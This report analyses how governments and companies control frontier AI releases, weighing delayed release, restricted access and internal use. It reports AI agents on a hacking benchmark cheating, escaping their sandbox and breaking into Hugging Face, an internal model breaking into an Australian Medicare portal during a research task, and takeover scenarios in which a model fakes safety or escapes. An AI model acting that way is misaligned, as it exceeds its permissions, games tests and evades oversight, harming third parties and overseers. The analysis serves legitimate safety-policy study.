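Allied governments found that their safety testing depended on American decisions. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the directive had barred all foreign nationals from both models, which on its face included the institute's British staff. The institute's access has always been voluntary, and Britain has no power to make an American company hand over an unreleased model. The directive showed that the company might not be free to share one even if it wanted to.

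The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but ITPro could not confirm Anthropic's reason. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in Parliament, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

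The US government may or may not have caused the break in AISI's access. The June order has the government help choose who gets a covered model early, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that fears another suspension might also withhold models from allied governments without being told to. AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but an institute without reliable access to new models cannot promise its government a warning.

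If allies lose access, American users also lose the benefit of allied testing. AISI built several of the most informative tests of hacking ability and has probed Fable's safeguards. Attacks that use an American model can also start in any country. Letting a trusted foreign institute test a model carries some risk of leaks, but much less than selling the model to the public a few weeks later.

This dependence affects everyday use as well as testing. A University of Surrey white paper, described in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), argues that Britain should rethink its use of foreign models in critical infrastructure now that the United States has shown it can withdraw them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the directive may be only the beginning of governments treating AI development as a security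 matter. An operator can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, but if both suppliers are American, a single policy could cut off access to both. The most dependable backup is an open-weight model run on the operator's own servers, but that model may well be Chinese, and no safety institute can get it fixed if it turns out to be dangerous.

### After an open-weight release

Once a model's weights are public, governments keep some power over people and companies, but not over the model itself. The June order directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That includes someone running GLM-5.3 at home, but investigators would have to identify them without the records a hosted service would have kept. The order does little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them.

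A government can also put pressure on download sites and companies that host open models for customers, if they operate in its territory. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model from the European market. The developer would have to take down its files, and European firms would probably stop offering the model, but existing copies would still run. American export rules are weaker still, because they generally do not cover software that its developer has already published. A letter like the one Anthropic received could have stopped an American company from publishing weights, but it would have had almost no effect if sent a day after publication.

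### Leverage under each form of release

A government can intervene most easily while a model is still internal, because an order to wait disrupts only the developer. To do so, it must know that the model exists and what it can do. California's reports on internal use and the EU's training notifications provide some of this information, whereas the June order relies on the developer to come forward.

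Restricted release makes it easier for governments to intervene and adds another control, the list of approved users. GPT-5.6 shows how easily a government can take over that list. Officials could check each of about 20 partners, but not each of 100 million subscribers. Once a hosted model is public, they mostly have to choose between changing its safeguards and turning it off.

When a company hosts a model for public use, a government can have the model shut down within hours by contacting that company. The threat of a shutdown becomes less credible as people come to depend on the model. Suspending Fable three days after its launch frustrated customers. If hospitals and power companies had built it into their work over three years, suspending it could have endangered lives, and officials would hesitate to order that even for a good reason. Frequent suspensions would also drive foreign customers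 towards open models that Washington cannot switch off.

Governments have nearly all their leverage over an open-weight model before its weights are published, and only the developer's home government is well placed to use it. The August framework appears to exclude open-weight models, although review before release matters most for them. The last opportunity to intervene with GLM-5.3 was the two weeks in August when Z.ai was running it as a hosted service, but China did not propose its export controls until October.

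## What is lost when the best models stay unreleased

Governments can stop a model most easily before its release, but hardly anyone outside the company then knows what it can do. Meanwhile, the developer can use the model freely, including to build the next one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, warns that safety policies aimed only at release may therefore do harm. The essay dates from about the end of June 2026, when Anthropic was still restricting Mythos and the US government had stopped Fable and limited GPT-5.6.

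### The case against delaying release alone

The argument is about AI taking over, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. It has four steps:

1. A company finishes a model that can do AI research by itself. Its staff can use the model, but the public can't.
2. The company uses this model to build a more capable successor. Because the model does the research, its goals largely determine the successor's.
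3. The company decides whether to release the successor. If the successor is capable of taking over, a safety check may not stop it. It could pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people making the decision or escape. Thieves could also steal it, and competition would push the company to release something so useful.
4. The best chance to intervene was therefore during step 2, which a delayed release leaves untouched. The delay only keeps the public, researchers and legislators from seeing what is coming.

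AI Futures Notes tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. It suggests that companies release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for their own research.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. Public models are months behind, so only the leading company and a few senior officials have seen how fast AI is progressing. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

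If AI does most of the research, a check at release probably comes too late. But an earlier release would make the successor safer only if outsiders noticed a problem in the public model and then persuaded the company to change how it used the model internally. One reader of the essay thought that models used internally posed a much greater takeover risk than released ones. If so, controlling internal use matters even more, and early release helps less, because a takeover could happen before there is anything to release.

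The gap between companies' internal models and public ones can grow even if companies delay release no longer than before. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a four-month delay gives staff a model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the public's model can. If AI research then doubled the pace of progress, the same delay would make that ratio more than three.

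### Misuse and rivals

AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because defenders lose access too and society gets less practice with each new level of ability. It expects delay to do harm in the long term, because the worst dangers may come from technologies that future AI invents, and coping with those would depend on how well society had managed AI in general.

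The long-term claim is little more than a guess, but good evidence supports the near-term concession. Restricting Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's partners about 20 weeks to look for flaws before an open-weight model matched its ability to build exploits.

The essay still argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February, 15 weeks before it sold Fable 5 to the public. But global catastrophe is a very high bar for delaying a release. A wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals would fall well short of that bar but still be a good reason to wait 15 weeks.

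A company could also keep its public models permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always had better models than attackers. AI Futures Notes accepts that this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term. However, it would cost the company a great deal of revenue and require unusual discipline. If the company later abandoned the strategy, public models would suddenly become much more capable, and society would be less prepared than if releases had been gradual.

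According to the essay, the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps rivals' research, which shortens the time available for safety work everywhere and reduces the leader's advantage. A developer can try to block the use of its model for AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable. That would give rivals less help, but it would also keep independent researchers from seeing how good the model was at AI research, which is, in the essay's view, the most important thing to know.

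### Two intrusions by unreleased models

Some dangers remain when a model is kept internal. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse it, and that testing just before release does little about theft. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal models caused harm even though no thief or malicious employee was involved.

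| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the intrusion | From 10 July | 19 June |
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | An experimental internal model |
| Assigned task | A test of hacking ability | A research question about spending on medicines |
| Who detected it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
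| When the public learned of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

The main model in the Hugging Face case was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running many copies of the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. The copies could not reach the internet directly, but they could use a service that installs software packages. They turned this service into a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Then they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tasks.

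Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale when its agents, during internal tests, copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. The tested model had weaker safeguards than customers' copies. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold, so in this respect testing a model internally was more dangerous than selling it.

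OpenAI missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the company's tests. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the more capable model "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

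In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model struggled to find the figure, it broke into the portal and ran commands there, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026) quotes the defence minister as saying that the portal held only aggregated data.

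OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another four weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said in the email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a later public statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

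Both cases support the claim that delaying release does not prevent harm, but neither shows that releasing the models would have helped. The intrusions happened during training and testing, which come before release under any policy. Better internal monitoring would have been more useful than release. OpenAI had a system for checking models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

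The public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion within a week and of the Australian one after 97 days, mainly because only Hugging Face noticed its intruder. A duty to notify victims promptly would have helped Australia more than access to the model.

### What outsiders learn from a release

Many users find faults that a few testers miss, because they give a model more varied work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. Real work exposed these faults, but OpenAI found them without a public release.

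A restricted release can therefore provide much of this benefit, and sometimes more than a public one does. Paying users get Fable with its safeguards on, which can hide how the underlying model behaves. According to a comment under *Model access for third parties*, Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, did not have access to Fable without its strict limits on AI research, while OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without such limits. One vetted tester with full access may learn more about a model's dangerous abilities than thousands of ordinary subscribers.

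Public understanding depends more on release. Developers can publish information about a model they keep back, as Anthropic did with a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes. A system card is useful to specialists, but the company chooses the evidence in it, and few legislators will read 244 pages. People who use a model at work can judge for themselves what it does well, though they will still underestimate it if its most dangerous skills are blocked.

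News of an incident can also change minds, even if the public has no access to the model. Information Age reported that the Medicare breach led Australia to set up a task force and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But incidents are an unreliable way to inform the public, since people learn of them only after the harm and only if someone discloses them.

### Defence and concentrated power

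AI Futures Notes guesses that giving a model to a limited group of partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That seems too pessimistic for defence, since a large software company's fixes protect all its users. But restricted programmes admit some defenders too late. OpenAI, for example, admitted Hugging Face to its vetted programme only after the intrusion.

Restricted release does much less to limit concentrated power. Apollo Research has warned that a company could gain power by using AI internally without outsiders detecting it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for wide access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the latter.

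An account with OpenAI gives people only part of that power. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman does not present a range of competing providers as an alternative, and that OpenAI could remain a central provider while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. The company still sets the prices and rules, and it has far more computing capacity than its customers. If it ran 100,000 copies of a model for its own purposes and a small business could afford ten, they would have equally good AI, but OpenAI would have 10,000 times as much.

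Wide access is still a partial check on developers' power. Journalists, opposition parties and small companies are better off with a model as good as the developer's than with one a year older. The check is stronger when several companies sell comparable models, because customers can switch if one company cuts them off.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience" in some periods. Two months later, the company limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a commentary on that decision, raises the concern that officials who control access could also influence how models describe the world. Nobody has shown that the review of GPT-5.6 affected its political answers, but secret rules make such influence harder to rule out. A government that approves customers one by one also has considerable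 power, even if it never changes the model.

*Model access for third parties* ranks non-release as the most severe of five causes of unequal access, and its definition of non-release includes models shared only with partners such as the military or hardware suppliers. On this view, a restricted release can worsen the concentration of power by strengthening organisations that are already powerful.

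### Delaying without shutting everyone out

Outside testing gives supporters of delay a partial answer to the AI Futures argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The Hugging Face intrusion a few months later suggests that this judgement was sound.

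This access depended on the companies' goodwill. They could remove private details from the report, and could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their information. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the process. Outside testing can therefore teach experts much of what they would learn from a release, but only if testers can publish unflattering findings and companies can't withdraw silently.

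Delay can also cover internal use, the condition AI Futures Notes sets. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July intrusion, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model in November. These steps address the stage when a model helps build its successor, though both companies decided for themselves how long to wait.

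Another argument for withholding a model is that a company cannot fully undo a release. Even if it switches off a hosted model, it can't take back the answers rivals have collected or the research they have done with it. But delay also takes away time the public might have spent preparing, and that time can't be recovered either.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours an order almost opposite to the essay's. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and considers the best timing for people alive now. Under many of his models' assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That makes most sense if a finished model is safe to study inside the company. If the model can escape during testing or shape its successor, much of the danger begins before the pause. Bostrom also warns that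 a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Three policies compared

Suppose a company builds a new model every three months, each with the help of the last. If it releases each model immediately, staff and the public will both be using the sixth model after 18 months. If it delays each public release by six months but lets staff use the model immediately, staff will have the sixth model and the public the fourth. If staff must also wait six months before using each model to build the next, both groups will have only the second model. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

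| Policy | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | Highest in the near term, though more defenders get the model | Outsiders may spot problems sooner, but rivals' research speeds up | The internal-public gap is small, but the developer keeps control of hosted access |
| Delay release only | Lower until rivals release something similar | Little direct improvement, because internal use continues | The gap grows, to the benefit of the company and its partners |
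| Delay release and internal use | Lower until rivals release something similar | Lowest, if the company uses the time to test and secure the model | The gap stays small, but less careful rivals may take the lead |

Delaying only the public release is reasonable when there is a specific job to finish, such as repairing software or improving a classifier. It is a poor permanent policy because the gap between internal and public models grows while the risk inside the company remains. To limit misuse, a company can also block particular skills and release the rest of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable. This gives the public a fairly good idea of the model's general ability without giving everyone access to its most dangerous skills. AI Futures Notes argues that refusals suit biology especially well, since they can block dangerous help without hindering many defenders.

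Delaying internal use as well as release does most to prevent loss of control, but it is the hardest policy to check, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not when staff start using it to build another. Several existing duties also begin only at release. METR's pilot offers a better template for inspection, because it examined whole companies and METR designed it to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything.
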